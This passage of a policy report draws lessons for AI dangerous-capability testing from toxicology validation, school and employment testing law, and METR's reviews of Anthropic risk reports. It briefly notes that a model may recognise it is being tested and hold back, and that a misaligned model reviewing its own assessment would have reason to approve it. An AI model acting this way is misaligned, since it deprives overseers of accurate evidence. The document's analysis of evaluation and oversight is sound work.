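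Regulators at first accepted only positive results from this test, so a company with a negative result still had to test on guinea pigs. In 1997, scientists from Procter & Gamble, Unilever and Zeneca asked ICCVAM to accept negative results as well. The equivalent in AI testing is using a low score to support a rule-out claim.

The submission included mouse results for 209 chemicals. The mouse and guinea pig tests agreed on 86% of the 126 chemicals that had results from both. For the 74 chemicals with human data, the mouse test was right 72% of the time. The guinea pig tests were also right 72% of the time, so the new mouse test did no worse than the tests it would replace.

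A panel of 13 experts met in public in September 1998, after asking for original data and further statistical analyses. It unanimously recommended the mouse test as a stand-alone replacement, with some changes to the procedure. ICCVAM endorsed the recommendation but kept the guinea pig tests for metals and strong irritants. Three federal agencies announced in October 1999 that they accepted the test, and the OECD adopted it as a Test Guideline in April 2002. The process took five years from the submission to ICCVAM, and the published studies supporting the test went back to 1989.

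### Replacing the mouse test

The mouse test then became the standard for judging tests that use no animals. In 2021, the OECD adopted Guideline 497, which contains three "defined approaches" to skin sensitisation. A defined approach combines the results of several tests using a fixed rule rather than case-by-case judgement. Casati, Asturiol and colleagues (2022) explain the simplest one, "2 out of 3", in *Standardisation and international adoption of defined approaches for skin sensitisation*. One test measures whether the chemical binds to proteins, a second whether it activates skin cells, and a third whether it activates immune cells. If two of them agree, the approach uses their result.

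Before anyone could measure the accuracy of this rule, experts had to agree on which reference chemicals were skin sensitisers. OECD's *Supporting document to Test Guideline 497 on Defined Approaches for Skin Sensitisation* (2026) describes how they did it. After screening the mouse studies for quality, they could classify 168 chemicals, 135 as sensitisers and 33 as non-sensitisers. They also collected 2,277 results from tests on human volunteers, reported in more than 1,700 publications. But they could classify only 66 of the reference chemicals from human data, and only 11 of those were non-sensitisers.

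The table gives the main results. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity (sensitisers caught) and specificity (harmless chemicals cleared).

| Method | Compared with | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse test | Human data, 56 chemicals | 94% | 22% | 58% |
| 2 out of 3, all results | Mouse data, 168 chemicals | 74% | 85% | 79% |
| 2 out of 3, conclusive results only | Mouse data, 134 chemicals | 82% | 85% | 84% |
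| 2 out of 3, all results | Human data, 65 chemicals | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| 2 out of 3, conclusive results only | Human data, 55 chemicals | 89% | 88% | 88% |

The mouse test correctly classified 44 of the 47 chemicals that sensitise people but only two of the nine that don't, for an overall accuracy of 46 out of 56, or 82%. Calling every chemical a sensitiser would have been right 84% of the time, so balanced accuracy is the better measure here. Because only nine of the chemicals were non-sensitisers, the estimate of the mouse test's specificity is imprecise, with a 95% Wilson interval from about 6% to 55%.

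The "all" and "conclusive" results differ because of how the guideline treats scores near a cut-off. In the protein test, a chemical counts as positive if it uses up more than 6.38% of the sample proteins on average. An average between 4.95% and 8.32% is borderline, because a repeat could easily fall on the other side of the cut-off. If borderline results leave fewer than two tests in clear agreement, the outcome is inconclusive and the company needs more evidence. Leaving out the 34 of 168 chemicals with inconclusive outcomes raises balanced accuracy against the mouse data from 79% to 84%, so anyone quoting the higher figure should also mention that the method gave no answer for a fifth of the chemicals.

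Researchers proposed the "2 out of 3" rule in 2012. The OECD adopted it in 2021, after its expert group and the agencies leading the project had evaluated it for three years. By then, the individual tests had gone through their own validation.

### An unreliable yardstick

Accuracy figures like these depend on the reference data being correct, but repeating an animal test does not always give the same result. *Predicting toxicity of chemicals* examined repeat tests on 350 to 700 chemicals for each kind of hazard. On average across these hazards, a repeat of an OECD guideline test reproduced a toxic finding 69% of the time.

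Results vary most for milder effects. *Perspectives on variability of in vivo toxicology studies* reviews several analyses of the rabbit eye test. In one, repeat tests reproduced 73% of findings of serious damage and 94% of findings of no irritation, but only 33% and 16% of findings in the two milder categories. Another analysis merged the milder categories, and repeats reproduced 71% of those findings. For the mouse test, repeats reproduced only 52% of findings that a chemical needed no classification and therefore no warning label.

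The OECD's experts reached a more favourable conclusion about the mouse test. After they excluded poor studies, its classifications were highly reproducible, and the exceptions were mostly chemicals near a boundary between categories. They call this finding preliminary because few chemicals had several good studies. Some of the variability therefore seems to come from badly run tests, but a regulator who receives an ordinary study may not know how well the laboratory ran it.

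An unreliable yardstick can make a good test look bad. Suppose the old test is right for 80% of chemicals and a new one for 90%, and that their mistakes are unrelated. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

Anyone who treated the old test as the truth would conclude that the new one was 74% accurate. If the new test made mistakes only where the old test did, the two would agree 90% of the time. Judging new tests by their agreement with a flawed one therefore favours those that make the same mistakes.

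With Guideline 497, errors in the mouse test may have made tests on cells look less accurate than they were. The cell tests seemed to miss many sensitisers among chemicals that dissolve easily in fat. Natsch, Kleinstreuer and Asturiol (2023), in *Reduced specificity for the local lymph node assay for lipophilic chemicals*, found that the mouse test gives more false positives for such chemicals, so some of the apparent misses were probably correct results.

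Another approach in the guideline combines two of the laboratory tests with a prediction from software of a kind that developers had trained partly on animal results. On conclusive results, this approach had a balanced accuracy of 81% against the mouse data but 69% against human data, whereas "2 out of 3" did slightly better against the human data than against the mouse data. With so few harmless chemicals, chance could explain much of that difference. Still, software trained on animal results could reproduce their errors, and an AI developer who validated a quick hacking test by its agreement with an older benchmark would run the same risk.

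Experts disagree about how to use animal tests to judge new methods. Van der Zalm and colleagues think that when regulators compare a new method with an animal test, they should base the agreement they expect on how much the animal test's own results vary. A US National Academies committee that advised the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was more cautious. In *Building Confidence in New Evidence Streams for Human Health Risk Assessment* (2023), the committee found too few good reviews to say in general how variable animal tests are. It recommended judging new methods mainly on their own repeatability, their range of application and their value for protecting health. This approach keeps errors in animal tests from distorting the assessment of new methods, but it leaves regulators without a single accuracy figure.

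### Slow trials and context of use

Van der Zalm and colleagues complain that ring trials are long and expensive and require many organisations to coordinate. They also say validation has become more rigid in practice than its designers intended, even though Guidance Document 34 allows flexibility.

Adopting a test can take longer than the laboratory work. The ring trial for the skin-cell test in Guideline 497 lasted less than a year and ended in early 2010, but the OECD did not adopt the test until 2015. Ring trials expose faults that a developer working alone would probably miss. Some methods have had problems because plastic dishes made by the same company but bought in different regions affected the results differently. Others failed because their developers transferred them to other laboratories before they were ready.

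The OECD began revising Guidance Document 34, which covers the validation of test methods, in April 2023 and expects to finish in 2027. According to *Update to OECD Guidance Document 34 on the validation of methods*, a conference programme from the European Society of Toxicology In Vitro, the new version will set clearer criteria for when a method is ready for validation, give practical advice on training laboratories before a method is transferred to them, and cover defined approaches. If developers follow the advice, fewer ring trials should fail for avoidable reasons.

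Regulators have been paying more attention to context of use. The National Academies committee advised the EPA to replace the vague phrase "fit for purpose" with "intended purpose and context of use". It also advised against using the word "validity" without saying which kind.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) went further in *General Considerations for the Use of New Approach Methodologies in Drug Development*, a draft for drug companies published in March 2026. The draft says "the test does not necessarily need to be validated" for the FDA to consider a new method. A company might use such a test to help choose a dose, for example, or to decide how closely to monitor patients in a trial. FDA staff would weigh the result with everything else they know about the drug. The draft still describes validation as critical to establishing that a method's data are reliable for a specific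 situation, so staff may give an unvalidated result little weight.

This leniency would suit decisions like OpenAI's about Astra, where people weighed the test results, but not a rule that automatically delays any model scoring above 50%.

### What carries over to AI tests

A regulator could apply several of these steps to the hypothetical hacking test with little change. It could state which decision the test is for, publish the protocol and define a borderline range. With 200 independent tasks, that range might run from 43% to 57%. A model that scored within it would need further testing, and the default rule would determine whether its developer had to delay release in the meantime.

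A ring trial should also be practical, since several teams can run copies of the same model. It would reveal settings that the protocol does not specify, such as the reasoning setting that determined whether one xAI model met the company's MASK limit.

Different teams could agree on a score and still miss some of what the model can do, because teams with the same weak tools would get the same low score. A chemical protocol gives testers as few choices as possible, but testers looking for the limits of a new model need to adapt their tools to it. An AI protocol could instead specify when testers may stop, such as when another 100 hours of work has raised the score by less than one percentage point.

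Toxicologists also have a faster route for tests that closely resemble an accepted one. The developer shows that the new test shares the essential features of the original and performs comparably on a short list of reference chemicals. *Validation of the Epi2SensA Method Using the EpiDerm™ Model for Skin Sensitization* used such a list of 14 sensitisers and six harmless substances. A regulator that had to replace leaked hacking tasks could do something similar by testing a standard set of older models on the new tasks. If those models predated both sets of tasks, none could have trained on either, so a change in their scores would show how much harder or easier the test had become. But this comparison would reveal little about tasks that only the newest models can do.

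Coded samples protect against bias among laboratory staff, and AI testers could hide a model's identity from graders in the same way. But unlike a chemical, a model may recognise that it is being tested and hold back. Publication is also riskier for AI tests, because published tasks could end up in training data. Guidance Document 34 calls for a public protocol and for supporting data that experts can review. An AI tester could publish the protocol but would have to restrict the tasks to reviewers.

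Several generations of AI models would pass in the five years that the mouse test took. New models may also differ so much from those used to validate a test that they fall outside its applicability domain, as metals did for the mouse test. A regulator could validate the grading and the choice of tasks once, then require fresh evidence about elicitation for each model.

Predictive accuracy is the hardest step to transfer to AI testing. Toxicologists had 168 agreed reference chemicals for Guideline 497 and still could not measure specificity in humans well. AI testers have only a handful of models known to have helped attackers. Guidance Document 34 covers tests for effects that lack adequate reference data. Developers of these tests can demonstrate reliability and argue for relevance from available related evidence, and the document recommends reviewing the tests periodically.

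For now, most tests of dangerous AI capabilities would have to rely on that provision. The provision could reasonably support a light duty, such as further testing after a high score. It gives much weaker support for lifting a duty after a low score. The mouse test's sponsors had to submit data on 209 chemicals to justify that use.

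## Validity requirements in education and employment testing

American schools and employers used tests for decades before the law required anything like the validation a company must do before regulators will accept a new toxicity test. The requirement came once scores could be used to deny people diplomas or jobs, or to sanction a school.

### Federal review of state school tests

States that accept federal money for schools with many poor pupils must test reading and mathematics every year from third to eighth grade, and once in high school. The scores help decide which schools need intervention, so they are trigger scores. Federal law requires these tests to be valid and reliable for each purpose states use them for. The US Education Department checks this in a process called peer review.

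Under the Education Department's 2018 guidance, a state submits a file covering every stage of a test, from its design and security to the reporting of results. The file must include four kinds of validity evidence, showing that the questions match what the state expects pupils to learn, that they require the intended kind of thinking, that the parts of the test relate to one another as they should, and that scores relate sensibly to other measures. The state must also show that it set its cut scores by a sound method with qualified panellists, and estimate how consistently the test sorts pupils into the categories those scores create. AI developers seldom publish a comparable estimate of consistency.

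A small panel of outside testing specialists reads the file and writes notes to advise Education Department officials, who decide whether the test meets, substantially meets, partially meets or does not meet the requirements. A state that falls short usually keeps using its test while it gathers more evidence, but the department can attach conditions to the state's funding.

Most states have fallen short at first. By the summer of 2006, near the end of the first large round of reviews, only about ten had full approval. The Education Department told most of the others that approval was pending and denied approval to Maine and Nebraska. When reviews resumed in 2016 after a break, the department again asked most states for more evidence.

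Maine had started giving all its eleventh-graders the SAT, a university admissions test. The SAT may predict university performance well, but Maine had not shown that it covered the state's own school standards. Maine later added mathematics questions and won approval. Nebraska had let school districts use their own tests, which made it hard to show that results from different districts meant the same thing. Its legislature switched to statewide tests in 2008. The demand for evidence therefore changed the states' tests as well as their documentation, although Nebraska gave up a system many teachers valued.

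The burden is hard to quantify because a state would need much of this evidence to build a decent test anyway. A file can contain hundreds of documents, including reports of studies the state has to commission, such as a comparison of every question with the state's standards. States that share a test can submit the common evidence once, then add evidence about how each state ran the test.

Timing has been a bigger weakness, because states usually submit their main evidence after first giving a test, when they have the real results that some of it depends on. The Education Department also suspended reviews in December 2012 to rewrite its guidance, and many states introduced new tests in the spring of 2015, before reviews had resumed. Such a delay would matter more for AI, where a release based on a faulty low score may be impossible to reverse.

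Peer review has also done little to make cut scores comparable. Each state decides what counts as "proficient", and reviewers look mainly at how it reached that decision. When federal statisticians placed the states' 2005 standards on the scale of a national test, many states' cut scores for proficient fourth-grade reading fell below that test's "Basic" level. A state could follow a respectable procedure and still set an easy standard, and it had an incentive to do so because low pass rates brought sanctions.

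### A diploma test and what schools had taught

In 1978 Florida made a diploma depend on passing a functional literacy test, which asked pupils to apply reading and arithmetic to everyday tasks. After three attempts, about 2% of white seniors and 20% of Black seniors in the class of 1979 had still not passed. Some of the students who had not passed sued in *Debra P. v. Turlington*.

In 1981 a federal appeals court held that Florida could not withhold diplomas from pupils who failed its functional literacy test unless it showed that the test covered what its schools had actually taught. The court required this even though the trial judge had accepted that the test measured functional literacy. A pupil who fails an arithmetic test may never have been taught arithmetic, and it would be unfair to punish the pupil for that even if the score is accurate.

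The courts let Florida keep using the same scores to select pupils for remedial teaching. A low score supports that decision even if the school is to blame, since a pupil who was never taught arithmetic needs the lessons. Withholding a diploma also requires an assumption about why the score was low. For the same reason, an AI regulator that took a cut score that triggered a light duty and used it to trigger a heavy one would need a new validity argument.

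Florida then collected the evidence by surveying teachers and pupils, having districts report on what they taught, and sending people to visit the districts. The trial court accepted this evidence in 1983, and an appeals court agreed the following year. Much of it came from teachers and districts, few of whom would want to report that they had skipped required skills. But the earlier ruling did make the state investigate whether schools taught those skills, which it had previously assumed.

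### When an employer has to validate a test

The employment rules grew out of *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test for certain jobs. The US Supreme Court found that these requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers and that neither was significantly related to doing the jobs well. It held that they violated Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment, even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate.

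Federal agencies then disagreed about what proof an employer needed, and by 1978 two sets of guidelines were in use. Four agencies replaced them with a single set, the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). One of the four was the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII.

The Guidelines do not require every employer to validate every test. The duty begins when a selection procedure has an "adverse impact" on a group defined by race, sex or ethnicity. As a rule of thumb, agencies look for a group whose selection rate is less than four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group. Suppose 120 of 200 white applicants pass a test, or 60%, and 40 of 100 Black applicants pass, or 40%. The ratio is

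0.40 / 0.60 ≈ 0.67

which is below 0.8, so the employer should either validate the test or change its procedure.

This ratio is itself a crude trigger score. If two groups of 20 applicants each have a true pass rate of 50%, the ratio will fall below four-fifths by chance about 46% of the time. The ratio can also miss large differences. If 90% of one group and 80% of another pass, the ratio is 0.89, although the second group fails twice as often. To deal with both problems, the Guidelines let agencies disregard gaps based on small numbers and act on gaps that meet the four-fifths threshold but are statistically and practically significant, so the ratio starts an inquiry without deciding its outcome.

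An employer can then defend the test with any of three kinds of study. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion hostile to the Guidelines, counts the documentation items that are essential under the Guidelines for each kind.

| Kind of study | What the employer shows | Example | Essential items |
|---|---|---|---|
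| Criterion-related | Scores predict or correlate with important parts of job performance | Sales staff who scored higher go on to sell more | 34 |
| Content | The test is representative of important parts of the job | Applicants for a typing job type a letter | 19 |
| Construct | The test measures a characteristic that matters for doing the job well | A test of spatial reasoning for crane operators | 25 |

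The Guidelines do not let employers rely mainly on a content study to support a test of mental processes such as intelligence, because a list of tasks cannot show that the test measures the trait those tasks require. A similar restriction would suit AI tests presented as measures of a general ability.

A study that lacks an essential item counts as incomplete unless the employer justifies the omission. The Office of Legal Counsel cites the law professor Gail Heriot, who finds the requirements incomprehensible to a typical employer and mentions a popular 192-page handbook on them. A reviewer could hardly judge a study without some of the information on the lists, such as how the employer measured job performance and how widely scores varied. But a small company is unlikely to produce such a study without hiring a specialist.

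### A weak study in court

In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the Supreme Court closely examined an employer's validation study and rejected it. Albemarle ran a paper mill in North Carolina where Black workers had long been confined to the lower-paid jobs. Applicants for the better jobs had to pass two general ability tests. Shortly before trial, the company hired an industrial psychologist to show that the tests were related to the work.

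The psychologist compared employees' scores with their supervisors' ratings. Supervisors rated workers by comparing them in pairs and picking the one who did the better job. In several groups of jobs, workers with higher scores tended to get better ratings, and the trial court accepted this as proof.

The Supreme Court found four faults in the company's study. The correlations were significant for some jobs and tests but not for others, and nobody had analysed the jobs to show that results from one applied to another. The supervisors' instructions were so vague that no one could tell what they were rating. Most of the jobs studied were near the top of their lines of progression, but the company used the tests to hire for entry-level work. Finally, the study covered experienced white workers, while the people taking the tests were younger, mostly inexperienced and often not white.

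Only the first fault would have been obvious from a table of correlations. The others concerned the links between the study and the decision: what the ratings meant, and whether results for one set of jobs and people carried over to another. Reynolds's check for gaps between links would catch the last two faults. An AI developer would have the same trouble with ratings if it asked experts to judge how dangerous models were without defining "dangerous".

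The Court did not require a perfect study, and it sent the case back to the trial court to decide what should happen next. It based its objections partly on guidelines that the EEOC had issued in 1970. These written standards helped because the judges could compare the study with them instead of inventing a theory of testing. Even so, the ruling came nine years after the workers sued in 1966.

### The Guidelines in December 2026

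On 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the federal government's own Guidelines were unlawful and unconstitutional because they push employers to make decisions based on race. Under its reading of Title VII, tests of aptitude and knowledge are presumptively related to the job, and only "irrational or arbitrary practices with no plausible job-relatedness" can create liability. Few employers would need a validation study under that standard. The company in *Albemarle* would have had a much easier case, because general ability plausibly helps people work in a paper mill.

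The DOJ opinion does not change Title VII or stop workers from suing (Zheliabovskii, 2026, *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*). Under the statute, once a worker shows that a practice causes a disparate impact, the employer must prove that it is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". Even if the employer proves this, the worker can win by identifying an equally effective alternative with less impact that the employer refuses to adopt.

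The agencies have withdrawn from the Guidelines at different speeds. The Department of Labor's *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations* removed the department's copy of the Guidelines, effective 26 October 2026, because the president had revoked the order behind the regulations. The government's personnel office, OPM, deleted references to the Guidelines from its hiring rules but kept the requirement that employment practices be job-related and based on sound job analysis.

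The EEOC's copy matters most to private employers. According to the law firm Ogletree, the commission planned to publish a final rule in November 2026 that would rescind it from January 2027, and to deal with the recordkeeping requirements in a separate proposal. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the planned rescission went to the White House for review. The final rule does not seem to have appeared by early December, so the EEOC's copy has apparently not been rescinded, although the government considers it unlawful.

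Employers may not gain much from its removal. Ogletree notes that they would lose an accepted way of proving their defence but could still face private lawsuits and state enforcement. SIOP (2025), the professional society of industrial psychologists, opposes rescission and wants a modernised replacement if it happens. Its members earn money from validation work, but the legal concern is reasonable. In August, experts quoted in *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance 'Gray Area'* (Maurer, 2026) advised employers not to abandon validation studies. The question has also become more pressing as employers use AI to screen applicants. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues that any screening device must still meet the old test of measuring what the job requires.

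### Making the duty conditional

Requiring validation only when a score does harm saves a great deal of work. An employer whose test excludes no group disproportionately does not have to pay to validate it. AI regulators could save effort in the same way by requiring a full validity argument only for scores with serious consequences.

However, the employment version has a large gap because it can miss a worthless hiring procedure that selects every group at about the same rate. With enough applicants, for example, an employer that hired by tossing a coin would pass the four-fifths comparison, so the comparison would not prompt a validity study.

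The condition can also encourage employers to change the result without improving the test. The employer in the earlier example could lower its cut score until 85% of white applicants and 70% of Black applicants passed. The ratio would rise to 0.82, and the pressure to validate would mostly disappear. That might be a good outcome if the old cut score was needlessly high, but nobody would have found out whether it was. The Office of Legal Counsel worries about a more direct response, citing New Haven, Connecticut, which threw out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done better. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled that the city had violated Title VII because it lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable.

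The opinion also objects on practical grounds that employers often cannot know whether a test has an adverse impact until they have analysed their results by race and sex, and that almost every practice affects some group more than another. The four-fifths rule and the allowance for small numbers partly address this objection, but employers still have to collect the data.

The choice of what triggers a validation requirement would matter even more for AI. A rejected applicant knows about the rejection and can complain. If a hacking test wrongly clears a dangerous model, the developer has no reason to complain, and the eventual victims do not yet know they will be harmed. A rule that required validation only when a score burdened somebody would therefore cover false alarms but not misses. It would also tempt regulators to set the cut score so high that few models reached it and few developers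 demanded a justification. A validity argument should be required whenever a score determines whether a serious duty applies, including when the score lifts the duty.

### Judging a file from the party that wants approval

Peer review of school tests covers favourable results, because a state has to defend its test whether or not anyone complains. Its weakness is that the state assembles the evidence for review. This is partly unavoidable, since the state has the data and the contracts with the test's makers, just as an AI developer has the model and the logs. But the state also chooses which studies to commission and how to describe them, and the reviewers read those studies without repeating them.

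Reviewers can easily see when something is missing from a file, as they did with Maine's use of the SAT, but they are less likely to notice a fault in a study that looks complete. In *Albemarle*, the workers' lawyers had a strong incentive to look for such faults and could question the psychologist about the study's method. A panel that received only a summary might have learned that supervisors rated the workers, but not how little guidance the supervisors had.

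An AI rule could reduce this problem without litigating every review. It could require developers to register studies in advance, which would expose any they abandoned, and let reviewers rerun a sample of the tests. Rerunning tests is more practical for AI than for schools because a copy of a model can take the same test again with no memory of the first attempt.

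## Who would review the arguments

An outside team could confirm the score of the model that got 40% by rerunning the hacking test. The rerun would not show whether 50% was the right threshold, or whether the model could get into a network by tricking an employee. To judge those questions, someone has to read the developer's argument and look for flaws.

Reviewing a validity argument takes people who know how attackers work and how measurements go wrong. They may find a serious fault without the engineers, computing power and model access needed to run a test. In *Albemarle*, nobody had to retest the mill's workers to see that the supervisors' instructions were too vague. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes outside evaluations as additional evidence for claims about a model's capabilities and safeguards, but somebody still has to decide whether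 the evidence supports those claims.

### What a reviewer has to be able to do

A reviewer of the hacking test should be free to reject the definition of the capability or the cut score, as well as the arithmetic. If the developer assumes that breaking in is the hardest part of a serious attack, the reviewer might ask security firms where real attacks tend to fail. The reviewer should also question the developer's list of rebuttals, because a developer has little reason to include one that would defeat its case. The reviewer could write a separate list before reading the developer's, then compare the two.

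They also need transcripts of the model's runs, and they should choose which ones to read. If one run in ten is faulty, a reviewer who reads 29 random runs has about a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty run:

1 − 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.95

For a low score, the failed runs matter most, because they may show refusals or broken tools. The reviewer could rerun some of those tasks with their own tools to test the claim that more effort would not raise the score.

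The published review should also state what nobody checked. Otherwise, readers may assume that outside experts approved every step.

### METR's review of a 16-person survey

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The company's models had saturated most of its tests of autonomous work, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

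According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared with METR the survey questions, an internal review of the report and some results from monitoring whether its research was speeding up. METR also used material from an earlier review, including passages that Anthropic had removed from a public report.

METR mainly objected that the lowest answer staff could give in the survey was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". The result would have looked the same whether all 16 had put the chance at 40% or at zero. The wording may also have encouraged reassuring answers. One table of questions, for example, was about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

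Five of the 16 initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. It had counted one of the five as a no even though that person never directly answered the question. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone, but it had received only summaries of the conversations.

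Two of METR's objections would have applied even if the survey had been perfect. Anthropic had treated AI research as an early proxy for other dangerous research, reasoning that a model unable to automate AI research would not yet automate the other kinds. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it. METR also pointed out that AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it, for instance by running all the experiments while people chose the direction.

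METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It based this on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. It found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. A reviewer of a trigger score could likewise receive weak evidence from a developer for a conclusion that is probably correct. The reviewer should still require the missing evidence, because the developer may reuse its reasoning for its next model, when the conclusion could be wrong.

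The review changed fairly little. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April. It then wrote two versions, one about the report as it stood and one assuming Anthropic would make certain corrections. Anthropic was expected to clarify the missing survey answer, which let METR drop one significant objection and one minor one. METR published both versions on 8 May 2026, nine weeks after the review officially began and well after the model's release. A review that must precede release would need to start earlier or take less time.

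METR acknowledged that it lacked the expertise to investigate the proxy claim for weapons or cybersecurity, and that it did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave non-public evidence out of its report. Anthropic made no redactions, but it could have vetoed publication. METR said it wanted to limit such rights to redactions in future.

### Evidence the public cannot see

METR had much more access in its next large review. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that between 12 August and 29 October Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and interviews with researchers. METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models themselves.

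This time the dispute was over a cut score. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research depends partly on whether AI progress is twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the work. The company wrote in its public August report that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version added that the company had plausibly exceeded that factor overall, and METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in it. METR's main analysis of benchmark scores gave 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Changing one assumption about task difficulty produced estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

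Nobody could tell from such figures whether the true value was above or below 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone who read only the public version would have been more confident than Anthropic was.

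Those readers still cannot properly check METR's conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to say that material was redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

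Five days after METR's publication, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. The review may not have prompted the announcement. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that Anthropic had said in a stock-market filing earlier that week that it might imminently meet the threshold. Cotra works at METR but had not seen the unredacted assessment, and concluded from the published version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

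In an earlier essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that publishing evidence also lets outsiders judge the evaluators. If reviewers publish only their verdicts, a company can hire a friendly reviewer and few people will notice. Cotra also doubts that companies' current claims about losing control of AI are precise enough for anyone to verify. Filed arguments would make claims more precise, at least for well-defined capabilities such as hacking, because developers would have to commit to a definition, a threshold and their assumptions.

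Some secrecy is unavoidable, since an argument about hacking may describe attacks that would work. But reviewers who see the full text can judge the redactions. In March 2026, METR read an unredacted Anthropic report on sabotage risk and assessed how much was redacted, the reasons given, the balance with the public interest, and whether the redactions were material. A rule could require a similar assessment from every reviewer.

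### Outside evaluators under the EU Code

Appendix 3.5 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires developers to have qualified independent evaluators test a model, in addition to their own testing. The evaluators need expertise in the risk and experience evaluating models. They must have suitable information security and agree to protect any commercial secrets they need to see. The developer may not store or analyse the evaluators' test inputs and outputs without their permission, which makes it harder to train a later model on the evaluators' tests.

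The exceptions are for models that qualify as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model, and for developers that search early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, but still fail to appoint any. In the second case, the developer must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable. A regulator should look closely at such searches, because a developer could offer terms that few good evaluators would accept.

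Appendix 3.4 covers what evaluation teams need, including, where appropriate, access to the model's reasoning and to a version with the fewest safeguards. It treats at least 20 business days of evaluation time as appropriate for most risks and methods. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) finds that outside evaluators often receive little time and limited access or information, and criticizes the Code for not specifying what "appropriate" access means in practice.

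METR's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release was a shorter evaluation. METR (2026) had access for ten business days and ran only a few tests itself. It relied mainly on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview. Anthropic could edit the summary, though METR approved the final text. METR called the assessment preliminary, so it need not be judged as a full evaluation under the Code, but it would be weak support for a rule-out claim.

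More access also brings security risks, such as theft of the model. RUSI, a British defence think tank, consulted 39 experts and produced a matrix that lists the risks of each type of access (RUSI, 2026). A regulator could use a similar matrix to define adequate access for each kind of test.

The AI Office would have to examine the argument, because Appendix 3.5 requires outsiders to evaluate the model but not to review the developer's justification for going ahead. The qualifications listed for evaluation teams include research on the risk and experience designing tests, but not experience setting cut scores.

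### Comparing the candidates

Developers' own staff do most of the testing. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 public system cards and found that 68% were internal. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), in a report on third-party assessments, describes outsiders as confirming or supplementing the work of internal teams. Those teams know the model best, and a dissenting colleague can be a useful critic, as OpenAI recognises in its training guidelines. But their employer gains from a favourable answer. In Anthropic's August Risk Report, Claude reviews the company's misalignment assessment. That review may catch errors, but it cannot count as independent, since a badly misaligned model would have reason to approve the assessment.

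Government institutes do not depend on developers for money, and their staff may be able to use secret information about attackers, but they sometimes lack access to models. In September 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the British institute for testing. The EU's AI Office is better placed because it can demand access.

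A government could also license private firms to review arguments, as it licenses other inspectors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for outside audits in general because AI gets less rigorous independent scrutiny than consumer products or company accounts. Licensing would let a regulator set minimum qualifications and revoke the licenses of careless firms. But if developers chose their own reviewers, firms with a reputation for leniency would attract more business. The regulator could avoid this by assigning the reviewers and paying them from a fee charged to all developers.

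A standing scientific panel could include specialists in testing and in weapons or hacking. The panel that reviewed the mouse test for skin allergies worked in public and demanded original data. Such panels are too slow to examine every model, and they usually only advise.

The table compares these reviewers and adds the federally funded research centres proposed for the US scheme.

| Reviewer | Expertise and access | Independence | Power |
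|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own staff | Know the model best and can see most of the evidence | Employed by the company that wants approval | Can stop a release only if company leaders allow it |
| Outside evaluators working by agreement | Skilled at testing, but the developer controls access | Varies with funding and personal ties | Mostly limited to publishing, which the developer may restrict |
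| Government institutes | May have secret threat information; access can be voluntary | Independent of developers, but open to political pressure | Depends on the law |
| Licensed private verifiers | A regulator could set qualifications and guarantee access | Depends on who selects and pays them | A law could make release depend on their approval |
| Standing scientific panels | Broad expertise, but little capacity to run tests | Good if members disclose their interests | Usually advisory |
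| Federally funded research centres | Technical staff and secure facilities | Not funded by developers, but dependent on agencies | Agencies keep the final decision |

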